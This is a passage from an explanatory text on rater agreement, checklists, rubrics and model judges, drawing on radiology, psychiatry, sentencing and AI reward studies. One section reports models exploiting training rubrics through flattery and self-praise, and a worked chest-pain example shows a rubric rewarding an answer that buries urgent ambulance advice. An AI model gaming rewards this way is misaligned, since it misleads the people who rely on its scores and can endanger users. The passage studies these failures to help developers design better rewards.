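When verdicts are pass-or-fail and all mistakes are equally serious, letting raters override a rule helps only if more than half of their overrides are correct. Suppose the address rule gives the correct verdict on 900 of 1,000 replies, and raters override it 100 times. If 60 of those overrides are correct, raters fix 60 of the rule's mistakes and add 40 of their own, which raises the number of correct verdicts to 920. If only 40 are correct, the number falls to 880, and the developer would have done better to forbid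 overrides.

Banning overrides in the first case would make the raters agree more but reduce the share of correct verdicts from 92% to 90%. A rule without exceptions makes sense where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as with instructions for making a weapon, because even raters who were right in 90% of their exceptions might do more harm than good. It also makes sense where the cases are so uniform that an exception is almost never justified. Open judgment is more suitable early on, before the developer knows enough about the cases to write a good default, and for qualities such as warmth that nobody has managed to put into a rule.

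### What an override log should show

Each entry in an override log needs the rule's verdict, the rater's verdict and the reason for the difference. The rule's owner should also judge a sample of the cases without seeing what the rater decided. For the address rule, part of the log might look like this:

| Reply | Rule | Rater | Rater's reason | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formats a shipping label the user typed out | Fail | Pass | User supplied the address | Pass |
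| Corrects the spelling in a user's own résumé | Fail | Pass | User supplied the address | Pass |
| Gives a retired politician's home address | Fail | Pass | Public figure | Fail |
| Describes a teacher's house and street | Pass | Fail | A stranger could find it | Fail |

The first two entries share a reason, and the owner agrees with both. If this keeps happening, the developer should write the exception into the rule so that raters don't have to discover it. For the politician's address, the developer should make the opposite change and add a sentence saying that former public figures count as private individuals. The teacher's house shows why the log should cover overrides in both directions. If the form let raters excuse a failure but not challenge a pass, the labels would become more lenient over time, whether or not the individual overrides were justified.

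The log should also show how often each rater overrides each rule. If raters receive cases at random and override 10% of them on average, a rater with 100 cases will usually fall between 4% and 16% by chance alone. A rater at 30% is using a different standard. Federal court districts differed much more than this in how often they rewarded defendants for substantial help, and they had no common record of what the defendants had done to earn the reward. A short list of permitted reasons, with space for details, makes such comparisons much easier. For scores, the log should also record the size of each change, since two equally common exceptions can have very different effects.

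A log of overrides doesn't show the exceptions that raters missed. In the example with 1,000 replies, the raters correctly overrode the rule 60 times but followed it in 40 other cases where it was wrong. To find such cases, the owner has to judge some of the replies on which raters followed the rule. The Kentucky results suggest that the developer could also hide the rule's verdict on a random tenth of cases and ask raters only for their own. If raters disagree with the rule much more often when they can't see its verdict, some of them were probably following it because it was safer. Paid annotators have good reason to follow a rule they disagree with if a reviewer questions them every time they override it but never when they follow it.

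Hidden departures are harder to catch. A rater who thinks the rule is silly can falsely record that the reply contained no private address. The developer can have a second person answer only the factual question, without giving a verdict, and compare the two records. If the records tend to differ where the rule gives an unpopular answer, raters are misreporting the facts to avoid the rule, which suggests that the override procedure is too burdensome or the rule is wrong.

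The developer can ask a model judge first for the verdict the rule gives and then for its final verdict, and repeat each case several times. An override that appears in only two runs out of five is mostly occasion noise, even if the model gives a persuasive reason for it. The developer should also run the same cases with overrides switched off to see which verdicts change.

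## Breaking a judgment into a checklist

Two raters who follow the same guideline can still notice different features of a case and weigh them differently. A checklist is meant to prevent this by having raters judge each feature separately and combining the answers by a fixed rule. Radiologists have described breast scans with such a system since the 1990s, and they agree much better on some features than on the final category. Medical educators reported a worse problem in 1999, when experienced doctors scored lower than students on a checklist for interviewing patients.

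### How a checklist works

A checklist needs items, a separate verdict on each one, and a rule for combining the verdicts. The rule may add up points, count how many items a case meets, or go by the worst item. Differences in how much weight raters give each feature are a common source of pattern noise. Having everyone use the same rule removes these differences, although raters can still disagree about individual items.

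How much those disagreements matter depends on how close the case is to the line. American psychiatrists diagnose major depression when a patient has at least five of nine listed symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Suppose two doctors each judge every symptom correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on any one symptom 82% of the time. If the patient has eight of the symptoms, both doctors will almost always count at least five, so their diagnoses will agree 99% of the time. If the patient has exactly five, each doctor will reach five only 71% of the time, and the two diagnoses will agree just 59% of the time. (These figures ignore the special requirement about low mood and loss of interest.)

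The doctors were equally careful with both patients. Measured agreement on a checklist can therefore be excellent or poor depending on how many borderline cases the study includes.

### BI-RADS and breast scans

The American College of Radiology introduced the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS, in 1993. Before then, radiologists used terms inconsistently, and many reports did not make clear whether the result was positive or negative (Ojeda-Fournier and Nguyen, 2009, *How to improve your breast cancer program*). BI-RADS gives radiologists a fixed vocabulary. For a mass seen on ultrasound, they choose one term each for its shape, orientation, margin, and other features.

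The radiologist then assigns a category, which gives the likelihood of cancer and the recommended next step. Category 3 means the risk is below 2% and the scan should be repeated early. Category 4 means the finding is suspicious and calls for a biopsy or a similar procedure, and category 5 means the risk is above 95%. The most suspicious feature determines the category, even if several others are reassuring.

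In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* (Elverici, Zengin and colleagues, 2013), two experienced radiologists applied this vocabulary to ultrasound images of 245 breast lesions. They agreed most on orientation, which only requires deciding whether the mass lies parallel to the skin (kappa 0.66). They agreed least on the margin, which requires choosing among five terms, such as "indistinct" and "microlobulated" (0.33). Kappa for the final category was 0.35.

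Both radiologists read the images again two months later. Each agreed with their own first readings far better than the two agreed with each other, with self-agreement kappas of 0.64 and 0.83 for the final category. Most of the disagreement was a lasting difference between the two radiologists rather than occasion noise, so having each of them read the images twice would have done little to reduce it.

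Giving radiologists fewer options might improve agreement on the margin. Elverici and colleagues compare their results with a 2006 ultrasound study in which radiologists only had to say whether the margin was well defined. Kappa was 0.67 in that study, compared with 0.32 to 0.40 in studies that used all five terms. The four terms for margins that aren't well defined all count as suspicious, so a radiologist who confuses two of them will usually still choose the same category.

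But the number of options can't be the whole explanation. The same 2006 study found a kappa of only 0.36 for the boundary between the mass and the surrounding tissue, which also has just two options in BI-RADS. Having fewer options helps when people can easily tell them apart.

In *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography*, Lazarus, Mainiero and colleagues (2006) had five radiologists read the scans of 94 lesions with biopsy results. Kappa ranged from 0.69 for the boundary on ultrasound to 0.18 for the density of a mass on a mammogram, and was 0.28 for the final category. For each category, the table shows the agreement that Elverici and colleagues found and the share of readings in Lazarus and colleagues' study in which the lesion proved to be cancer.

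| Category | Meaning | Kappa (Elverici and colleagues) | Cancer (Lazarus and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Probably benign | 0.42 | not reported |
| 4a | Low suspicion | 0.34 | 6% |
| 4b | Intermediate suspicion | 0.22 | 15% |
| 4c | Moderate suspicion | 0.33 | 53% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 0.65 | 91% |

The radiologists agreed most about the lesions that looked most like cancer and least about those in the middle. The categories sorted patients by risk very well, even though the five readers often chose different ones. Many of the disagreements were probably between neighboring categories. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 4a and 4b the same as one between 3 and 5, so it can be very low even when a scale is useful.

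The choice between 4a and 4b usually matters less to the patient than the choice between 3 and 4, which can decide whether there is a biopsy. When Elverici and colleagues treated category 4 as a single group, agreement (kappa) was 0.47, higher than for any of its three parts. Radiologists can still disagree about what to do. Berg, Campassi and Langenberg had five radiologists read mammograms of 86 lesions, and grouped their verdicts into just two actions, immediate investigation and later follow-up. All five agreed on only 47 lesions (55%).

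These studies measured agreement among radiologists who were all using BI-RADS, so they can't show how much the system improved agreement. Winfield, Payne and colleagues (2016), in *DCE-MRI, DW-MRI, and MRS in Cancer*, write that readers vary less with BI-RADS than with unstructured reports, but they give no figures. The clearer benefit is that a doctor who receives a report now knows what the radiologist recommends.

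### A fixed formula for prostate scans

A radiologist using BI-RADS has no formula for choosing between 4a and 4b. In PI-RADS, a similar system for prostate MRI, radiologists score a lesion separately on different kinds of MRI image, and a fixed rule turns these scores into a final score from 1 to 5.

Di Franco, Souchon and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of high-grade prostate cancer at multiparametric MRI*, tested this approach with 21 radiologists and 240 lesions. A computer calculated the final scores, so the radiologists could not combine the same items in different ways. Agreement was still only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.42. Unlike ordinary kappa, weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

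The formula carried the disagreement about the items into the final score. Readers matched the same images to the same written descriptions and still differed. For one 13-millimeter lesion, 17 readers gave a score of 2 on one type of image, two gave a 3 and two gave a 4. All 21 readers agreed on which zone of the prostate a lesion was in for only 142 of the 240 lesions. The rule for combining the scores depends on the zone, so a mistake about this seemingly factual item can change how much the other items count.

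Agreement rose to 0.56 when Di Franco and colleagues gave each half of the prostate a single score instead of scoring each lesion. The radiologists and the scans were the same, but many halves contained nothing suspicious and were easy to agree on.

In *Intraobserver and Interobserver Agreement between Six Radiologists Describing mpMRI Features*, Jóźwiak, Sobecki and Lorenc (2023) split PI-RADS into its separate items and had six radiologists judge 32 lesions. They measured agreement with AC1, an alternative to kappa that tends to be higher when one verdict is very common. The two measures are not interchangeable, since the same set of readings in *Magnetic resonance imaging in diagnosis of indeterminate breast (BIRADS 3 & 4A)* had a kappa of 0.21 and an AC1 of 0.65.

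| Item, on one type of image | Agreement (AC1) |
|---|---|
| Is the lesion darker or brighter than its surroundings? | 0.98 |
| Is there an abnormality? | 0.96 |
| Is the margin well defined? (two options) | 0.53 |
| What kind of margin is it? (seven options) | 0.16 |
| What shape is it? (detailed list) | 0.15 |

Agreement on the overall PI-RADS score was 0.33. The first two figures are inflated because the radiologists had reference images showing where each lesion was. Grouping the shapes into three broad types raised agreement only from 0.15 to 0.26, so the shape item probably needs a better definition as well as fewer options. Interviews showed that "invasive" was also unclear. Some radiologists thought it meant that a lesion extended outside the prostate, while others also counted lesions that had spread into a neighboring zone.

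The three most experienced radiologists agreed with each other less than the other three did on several items, including whether a lesion was invasive. Yet they flagged 97% of the significant cancers, against 85% for the less experienced group, and a slightly higher share of the lesions they flagged were significant cancers. A developer who chose raters by their agreement on those items would have picked the less accurate group. With only three people in each group, this may be a coincidence. In Di Franco and colleagues' larger study, the experienced readers were both more accurate and more consistent.

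In 2019 the designers of PI-RADS revised its definitions, partly to improve agreement. *Inter-reader agreement of the prostate imaging reporting and data system version v2.1* (Wen, Ji and colleagues, 2022) combined 12 studies of the new version, with kappas from 0.42 to 0.89. In studies that tested both versions, the average kappa was 0.64 for the new one and 0.57 for the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Di Franco and colleagues found 0.42 for the new version and 0.44 for the old. As with breast scans, readers agreed more on the more obvious lesions, with a kappa of 0.70 at a cutoff of 4 and 0.58 at a cutoff of 3.

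A checklist can produce better agreement when its items are about what has changed. In *Validating Brain Tumor Reporting and Data System (BT-RADS) as a Diagnostic Tool* (Almalki, Basha and colleagues, 2024), five radiologists compared each patient's brain scan after tumor surgery with an earlier one. Kappa was 0.89 for whether there was a new lesion and 0.75 for the final category, but 0.54 for changes in the part of the tumor that absorbs contrast dye, where the radiologists had to decide whether any growth was more or less than 25%. They also knew how each patient was doing, which probably increased their agreement on the final category.

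### Symptom lists in psychiatry

Psychiatrists cannot confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, so they have relied heavily on agreement among clinicians. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-III, which replaced general descriptions of disorders with explicit criteria. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes how researchers have since tested each major edition in field trials.

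*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reported low agreement between clinicians on some of the most common disorders. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and kappa was 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder. It was higher for post-traumatic stress disorder, at 0.67, and for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, at 0.78.

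The field trial team called kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good," although most of that range is usually called "moderate." *Causality in Psychiatry* discusses the objection that this made the new diagnoses look more reliable than earlier standards would have. Depression, with a kappa of 0.28, was still rated "questionable" under the new labels.

Criteria for depression list the symptoms a clinician should count, but not how to ask about them. One clinician may accept a patient's first answer about sleep, while another asks three more questions. A scripted interview removes much of this freedom. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020) interviewed 60 people twice with a computer program that supplied the questions. For 54 of them, the two interviews agreed on whether the person had ever had major depression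 (kappa 0.77).

We can't attribute the whole difference between 0.28 and 0.77 to the script, because the two studies had different patients and asked about different periods of life. Repeating a script can also repeat its mistakes. If a question about tiredness is badly worded, the patient may misunderstand it the same way both times.

Most human raters of AI models read a finished answer, so they all see the same evidence. Some developers instead have each rater hold a conversation with the model and then fill in a rubric. Like the clinicians in the field trials, these raters each gather their own evidence, so a fixed set of opening questions should make their scores easier to compare.

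### When experienced doctors score lower

Medical schools test practical skills with an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through a series of stations, and at many they interview or examine an actor playing a patient. An examiner either ticks off a checklist of what the candidate did or gives a global rating, a judgment of the whole performance.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, compared checklist scores with global ratings for 14 medical students, 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 family doctors. Each participant held 15-minute interviews with two actors playing psychiatric patients. The family doctors got the best global ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

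A likely explanation is that beginners and experts gather information differently. A student who doesn't yet know what matters may work through every standard question. An experienced doctor may suspect depression after two minutes, ask a few pointed questions to test the idea, and spend the rest of the interview on the patient's circumstances. The student's method scores higher on a checklist that gives a point for each standard question.

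Such a score can be highly reliable. Two examiners watching the same interview could agree perfectly about whether the doctor asked about sleep, appetite and family history, and the doctor could get nearly the same score on another day. But the score would still measure thoroughness rather than skill, and training the examiners or adding more of them would only make it measure thoroughness more precisely.

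The experiment has an important weakness. The three groups' diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the case against the checklist depends on assuming that the family doctors were better interviewers. That is plausible, and the global ratings support it, but an examiner may give a high global rating to someone who merely seems confident.

Global ratings also outperformed checklists in a 1998 study of surgical training by Regehr and colleagues. Experts' global ratings were more consistent from one exam station to the next, and they corresponded better with candidates' level of training and with independent assessments of the finished operations. Adding checklist scores to the global ratings made them neither more reliable nor more valid. Because the raters were experts, a developer can't assume that global ratings from untrained annotators would do as well.

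Wood and Pugh later challenged the idea that checklists generally miss expertise, pointing out that the evidence for it came mainly from the two psychiatry stations in the 1999 study. They compared checklists with rating scales at 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station showed improvement with training on the rating scale but not on the checklist. At 13 stations, scores on both rose equally.

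This is good evidence that a checklist can track growing skill. It doesn't fully answer Hodges and colleagues, because a fourth-year resident may not yet have developed the shortcuts of a doctor with many years in practice. Checklists may also suit internal medicine better than psychiatric interviews, since a doctor who skips part of a heart examination could miss something important.

Better checklist items can reduce the problem. For a patient who may be depressed, the checklist could give most of its points for finding out about suicidal thoughts and reaching a suitable plan, with few or none for each routine question. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, videotaped interviews to find out how experts' style differs from novices'. Item writers could then give credit for what experts do.

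Another fix is to add a global rating to the checklist so that examiners can recognize a good performance that the items missed, but this restores some of the freedom the checklist was meant to remove. A global rating can miss things too. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, warns that generic rating scales may define expertise too narrowly, and tests scales written for each case as an alternative.

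### How rubric scores become rewards

A rubric is the AI version of a checklist, and its score can directly determine what a model learns. A model judge decides which items each of the model's answers meets, and a program combines these verdicts:

reward = points for the items the answer meets / points available

The method is attractive for subjects such as medicine, where a program can't check the answer but an expert can list what a good answer should contain.

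The best-known medical rubrics come from *HealthBench* (2025), a test by OpenAI. Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 different criteria in all. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so an answer can lose points for dangerous advice. A model judges whether the answer meets each criterion.

Physicians also wrote answers for HealthBench, and those who worked without AI help scored well below recent models. The models may have written better replies, since doctors seldom write long messages to strangers. But the result also resembles that of the 1999 experiment. A long answer has more chances to meet a checklist item, and an experienced doctor may leave out details that seem unimportant for the patient. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

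Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training as well as testing. For each prompt, a model used a reference answer to help write 7 to 20 items and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers tried two ways of combining the items. In one, a program added up fixed weights, such as 1.0 for an essential item and 0.3 for an optional one. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score.

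The overall score worked better, which gives some support to combining a checklist with a global judgment. The best version improved results on a set of HealthBench conversations by up to 28%, in relative terms, over training with a judge that only rated each answer on a scale. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so part of this gain could come from learning to write the kind of answer that rubrics reward.

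*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) is a partly independent test. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues had a model turn each user's instruction into a checklist. A larger model scored answers on every item, and where possible, small programs also checked items, such as whether a text contained a particular word. The researchers then trained a model to prefer the answers that scored higher.

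The trained model gained 6 points on InFoBench, which also breaks instructions into checklists, and 4 points on the strictest measure of FollowBench, another test of following instructions. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, rose 3 points. The Arena-Hard gain is stronger evidence that the answers improved, because that judge did not use a checklist.

Models can also learn to exploit the rubrics used to train them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and colleagues report that this happened during training and that they added a rubric penalizing flattery of the user and self-praise. Stating that an answer is thorough and balanced doesn't help the user, but it may lead a judge checking for those qualities to give a higher score.

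The radiology results can help in writing rubric items. "Does the answer give the maximum daily dose?" is like asking whether there is a new lesion, and judges should mostly agree about it. "How empathetic is the answer, from 1 to 7?" is more like choosing among the seven kinds of margin. Two or three clearly different levels will usually be enough, unless finer distinctions affect what the model should learn. But a rubric of only easily checked items can miss the quality that matters most, just as the interview checklist may have missed the family doctors' skill.

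### Eight out of ten, and still the worse answer

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that he has had heavy chest pain for half an hour and that it is spreading to his left arm. He asks whether it could be heartburn. Answer A is friendly and well organized. It compares heartburn with heart pain, suggests trying an antacid, and recommends seeing a doctor tomorrow if the pain continues. Answer B says this could be a heart attack because the pain is spreading to his arm, and tells him to call an ambulance immediately and not to drive.

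A developer scores both answers with a general rubric for questions about symptoms:

| Item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's worry | Yes | No |
| Describes how heartburn feels | Yes | No |
| Names a warning sign of a heart attack | Yes | Yes |
| Lists risk factors for heart disease | Yes | No |
| Mentions other possible causes | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | Yes | Yes |
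| Says that it cannot make a diagnosis | Yes | No |
| Suggests questions to ask a doctor | Yes | No |
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | No | Yes |
| Avoids advising the user to wait | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** |

Careful judges would all arrive at these totals, because every item is easy to check. Yet Answer A gets twice the reward, even though following it could kill the man.

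Better weights would correct this. The developer could keep the first eight items at 1 point each, give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, and turn the last item into a 10-point penalty for advising him to wait. Answer A would then get 8 − 10 = −2 points, while Answer B would get 2 + 10 = 12 of the 18 available points, or 67%. Answer A would also fail under a rule like the one in BI-RADS, where one serious failure determines the verdict.

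But training will produce answers that the developer did not anticipate when setting the weights. Answer C contains everything in Answer A except the advice to wait, and the end of its sixth paragraph tells the man to call an ambulance. It meets every item and scores 18 out of 18. Answer B is still better for someone who may be having a heart attack and might not read that far, but the model will learn to write like Answer C.

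The developer could drop the checklist items that don't help in an emergency and require the advice about the ambulance to come first. A description of heartburn is useful to someone with mild discomfort after meals, but here it only delays that advice. Rubrics written for each prompt can reflect this difference if their writers recognize the emergency.

To find such problems before they spread, the developer can have doctors compare pairs of answers without seeing the rubric or its scores. The pairs should include answers from late in training, since an early model may not yet have learned to write like Answer C. If several doctors independently prefer the answer that scored lower on the rubric, the developer should ask them why. The developer can then turn a recurring reason, such as the urgent advice being buried, into a new rubric item and test it on new pairs.

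## Training raters on reference cases

A rater who has to score an answer's empathy from 1 to 7 can read a careful definition of empathy and still not know what a 5 looks like. Reference cases, which are examples with an agreed verdict, can show them. Doctors usually agree more after such training, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to a near tripling of kappa. The standard they share can also change over time. A pathologist who regraded American prostate biopsies about a decade after the original diagnoses gave scores so much higher that the same patients' death rate, adjusted for score, appeared to fall by 28%.

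### What a case adds to a rule

Raters can apply a scale differently even when its cutoffs are exact. On breast MRI scans, radiologists grade how much of the normal tissue lights up after an injection of contrast dye. The lowest grade covers up to 25% of the tissue, the next up to 50%, and so on, but radiologists usually estimate the percentage by eye. In *Inter- and intrareader agreement for categorization of background parenchymal enhancement at baseline and after training*, four breast specialists graded 119 scans with a kappa of 0.36. After training, they graded the same scans in a new order, and kappa rose to 0.48. A rater who has seen a few scans just above and just below 25% can compare new scans with them.

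Cases can also show what a rule covers. A radiology resident in *Background parenchymal enhancement in ultrafast MRI* had been counting blood vessels, lesions and image artifacts as normal tissue that had lit up. After training, the resident gave lower scores and agreed slightly more with a radiologist who had 25 years' experience. Subtracting a fixed amount from the resident's scores would not have worked as well, because the error varied with what else was in the scan.

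### Before and after training

In *Does Training in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) Improve Biopsy Recommendations?* (2002), Bassett, Lewis and colleagues had 23 doctors read mammograms of 54 lesions before and after a day of lectures on BI-RADS. The doctors' agreement with an expert consensus on the final category rose from a kappa of 0.31 to 0.45. They recommended a biopsy for 88% of the cancers, up from 73%, and for 51% of the benign lesions, up from 43%.

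But the doctors did not get measurably better at telling cancers from benign lesions. The area under the ROC curve, which measures this skill separately from how readily a doctor orders biopsies, did not change. Training seems mostly to have made them more willing to order biopsies. In this test set, where 19 of the 54 lesions were cancers, each doctor caught about three more cancers and ordered about three more unnecessary biopsies. If only one lesion in ten were a cancer, the same shift would lead to almost five more unnecessary biopsies for every extra cancer found.

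Beginners tend to gain more than experienced raters. In *A dedicated BI-RADS training programme*, Timmers, van Doorne-Nagtegaal and colleagues (2012) tested 55 Dutch breast screening radiologists before and after training, using two comparable sets of mammograms. Agreement with an expert panel (kappa) rose from 0.41 to 0.50 among new radiologists. Among experienced ones it went from 0.48 to 0.46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experienced radiologists may already have had firm scales of their own.

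The largest gain also came from beginners. Residents in *Training on contrast-enhanced ultrasound LI-RADS classification for resident radiologists* learned to classify liver lesions, and their kappa with experts rose from 0.28 to 0.78 and was still 0.78 three months later. By contrast, kappa among the 211 participants in *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?* rose only from 0.20 to 0.25 after a lecture. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because the thyroid study measured participants' agreement with each other rather than with experts. Still, teachers can only pass on a clear standard if they have one, and two of the five options in the thyroid study were for "doubtful" invasion.

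Agreement can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Outcomes and potential impact of a virtual hands-on training program on MRI staging confidence and performance in rectal cancer*, 42 participants agreed somewhat more about tumor shape after a course (0.64 before and 0.71 after, on a measure similar to kappa), but they still matched the experts' answer 77% of the time. The test had only seven cases, so this is weak evidence, but it shows why a developer should compare trained raters with the agreed verdicts as well as with one another.

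Most of these studies can't separate the effect of the cases from that of the explanation that came with them. Goedegebuure, Boellaard and colleagues (2026), in *Improving membranous urethral length measurements on prostate MRI*, came closer by comparing three kinds of training. Radiologists measured the length of a section of the urethra, a measurement that helps predict incontinence after prostate surgery. One group read instructions with annotated images, another worked through 40 practice cases with written feedback, and a third did the same 40 cases in a six-hour online class with experts. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.52–0.56 to 0.74–0.80, and the three groups did about equally well.

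A few good illustrations therefore helped about as much as 40 practice cases, at least for measuring the distance between two landmarks. Judging empathy may take more practice. The study had no untrained group, and everyone measured the same 20 test cases twice, so part of the gain may have come from familiarity. Goedegebuure and colleagues also cite earlier research with mixed results on feedback. In one study of prostate MRI, readers stopped improving after about 40 cases, and feedback increased their confidence but not their accuracy. In another, on rectal cancer, individual feedback mattered most.

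### Starting points for judges

English sentencing guidelines use a form of reference case, with a category of offense as the case and a starting sentence as the agreed verdict. For a street robbery with medium harm and low culpability, the starting point is two years, within a range of one to four. Roberts and Pina-Sánchez explain that the purpose is to have every court start at the same place in the range before adjusting for the details. Without a starting point, one judge might begin near the bottom of the range and another near the top, and their sentences could end up far apart even if they made identical adjustments.

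The Scottish Sentencing Council decided against starting points. It argued that they did not fit Scottish judicial tradition and would limit judges' freedom to tailor sentences to individuals. It also said that nobody had clearly shown that starting points make sentences more consistent, and that there was no evidence of inconsistency in Scotland for the offenses in question. The objection that their effect is unproven is fair, because England introduced starting points together with ranges, lists of factors and a fixed order of steps, so the modest gains there cannot be credited to any one of these.

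Scotland had earlier tried something closer to a library of cases. For eleven years, its judges could look up past sentences for particular offenses in an information system. Such a system shows judges what their colleagues do, so if their colleagues have all been too harsh, it will encourage them to be too harsh as well. A council that sets a starting point can at least choose one that differs from past sentences.

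A scale can also be wrong outside the range of its reference cases. England's Sentencing Council built a severity scale from its starting points for prison sentences, then extended it down to fines and community orders. Pina-Sánchez, Gosling and colleagues (2019), in *Have the England and Wales Guidelines Affected Sentencing Severity?*, point out that the extended scale rated five years in prison as little more than twice as severe as a community order. A developer whose reference answers all score between 5 and 7 would have a similar problem scoring a terrible answer.

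### How the scale for prostate cancer moved

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by looking at how the cells are arranged. They add the grades of two patterns to get a Gleason score, so two grade 3 patterns give a 6, and higher scores mean more dangerous cancer. In 2005, Peter Albertsen and colleagues published a study of 1,858 men whose biopsies dated from 1990 to 1992. A pathologist regraded the old slides between 2002 and 2004 without knowing the original scores, and the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. Semsarian, Ma and colleagues (2023) report in *Low-risk prostate lesions* that 38% of the biopsies originally scored 6 moved up and 5% moved down.

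This made the men's outcomes look better. The adjusted death rate from prostate cancer was 2.08 per 100 men per year with the original scores and 1.50 with the new ones, although the men and the deaths were the same. To see how this can happen, suppose 200 men have prostate cancer, and pathologists move 40 borderline cases from low grade to high grade. Six of those 40 men die.

| | Men | Deaths | Death rate |
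|---|---|---|---|
| Low grade, old standard | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Low grade, new standard | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| High grade, old standard | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| High grade, new standard | 140 | 36 | 26% |
| All men, either standard | 200 | 39 | 19.5% |

The borderline men had a death rate of 15%, higher than that of the other low-grade patients but lower than that of the high-grade ones. Moving them to the high-grade group therefore lowered the rate in both groups. A hospital that compared its new patients with its old ones in either grade would think treatment had improved.

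AI developers can make the same mistake. Suppose raters sort a model's replies into good and poor, and the developer tracks how often users complain about each kind. If the raters become stricter and call the weakest good replies poor, the complaint rate can fall in both groups even though users complain just as often overall. In Urology Times' *Decade long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, Albertsen said "the yardstick has changed" and advised researchers to have old slides read again before using them for comparison.

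Part of the rise in Albertsen's study could reflect the difference between one expert and the original pathologists. But Semsarian and colleagues describe a small study in which two pathologists regraded their own biopsies after about ten years, raising 8 of 23 scores and lowering 2. The regrading in both studies took place before the best-known rule change, in which an international conference widened the definition of grade 4 in 2005, so the pathologists' standards had already shifted without it.

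Such a change can be an improvement. *Overall and worst gleason scores are equally good predictors of prostate cancer progression* found that scores under the 2005 rules were higher than the older scores and predicted patients' outcomes better. Returning pathologists to the 1990 standards would have kept the scores comparable but made them less useful.

Training can also make raters overcorrect. In a 2001 Swedish study that Semsarian and colleagues review, pathologists scored 22.5% of images too low and 7% too high. After teaching, these figures fell to 9.4% and 4.1%. By 2013, however, *Standardization of Gleason grading among 337 European pathologists* reported that scoring too low "used to be prevalent" and that some pathologists now tended to score too high. Years of warnings about scoring too low may have encouraged them to score too high.

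### When raters copy the wrong feature

Every reference example has features other than the one it is meant to teach. If every high-scoring reference answer is long and full of bullet points, raters may conclude that length and bullet points deserve high scores. They will then agree with one another, but averaging their scores will not remove the shared error.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues described a related problem in *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2023), which examined 14 datasets that crowdworkers helped write for training and testing language models. The examples in the workers' instructions often followed recognizable patterns, which the workers repeated in their own questions. Models could do well on such a test by learning the patterns, so their scores overstated their ability. These workers were writing questions rather than judging answers, but a rater who is unsure of a rule has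 just as much reason to copy whatever the examples have in common.

To keep raters from equating length and formatting with quality, a developer can include a long, well-formatted reference answer that scores 2 and a plain two-sentence one that scores 5, with a reason for each score.

### Model judges with the wrong scale

A model judge's prompt can include reference cases as worked examples. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested 33 judges, each a different combination of model and method, on 4,501 AI answers to workplace tasks. People with experience in each occupation had scored the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. All 33 judges ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the workers more often than chance would, and the typical judge did so about 63% of the time.

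The workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest judge, scoring answers 3.2 points lower than the workers on average, while one fine-tuned judge scored them 1.2 points higher. These two judges ordered pairs about equally well (59.5% and 59.6%), so a developer who tested only their rankings would have missed the difference in their scores.

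Worked examples helped only a little. In a comparison that varied examples and presentation separately, adding examples raised the correlation between the judges' scores and the workers' scores by 0.02 to 0.03, while showing the judge all the answers to a task together raised it by 0.08 to 0.09. Judges that had both still scored answers too low, by a median of 1.6 points, so a handful of examples in a prompt was evidently not enough to match their scoring to the workers' scale.

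The best judge also ranked answers only slightly better than a simple program that had learned from workers' ratings which words tend to appear in well-liked answers. The judge ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and the program 64.3%. The program could not tell whether an answer was correct, so a judge can agree with people about as often as the best one here did by relying on surface features alone.

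Developers can correct a shifted scale with a sample of human scores, but they have to correct the quantity they plan to use, such as the average score or the share of answers above a cutoff. Lyu and Thompson adjusted each judge's scores to predict the workers' average, which removed almost all of the average error. The share of answers scoring 7 or more was still off by about 11 percentage points for the typical judge. Suppose workers give a certain kind of answer a 4, a 7 or an 8 equally often. The average is 6.3, so with a cutoff of 7, a judge that correctly predicts the average will reject all of these answers, although workers would accept two-thirds of them.

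Adjusting the judges to predict the chance of acceptance reduced the error to at most 0.1 points. But always predicting 61%, the share of answers that workers accept, did about as well. A judge with the right acceptance rate may still be accepting the wrong answers, so developers need to check both the rate and how the judge ranks answers, using answers they did not use for the adjustment.

### Comparing instead of scoring

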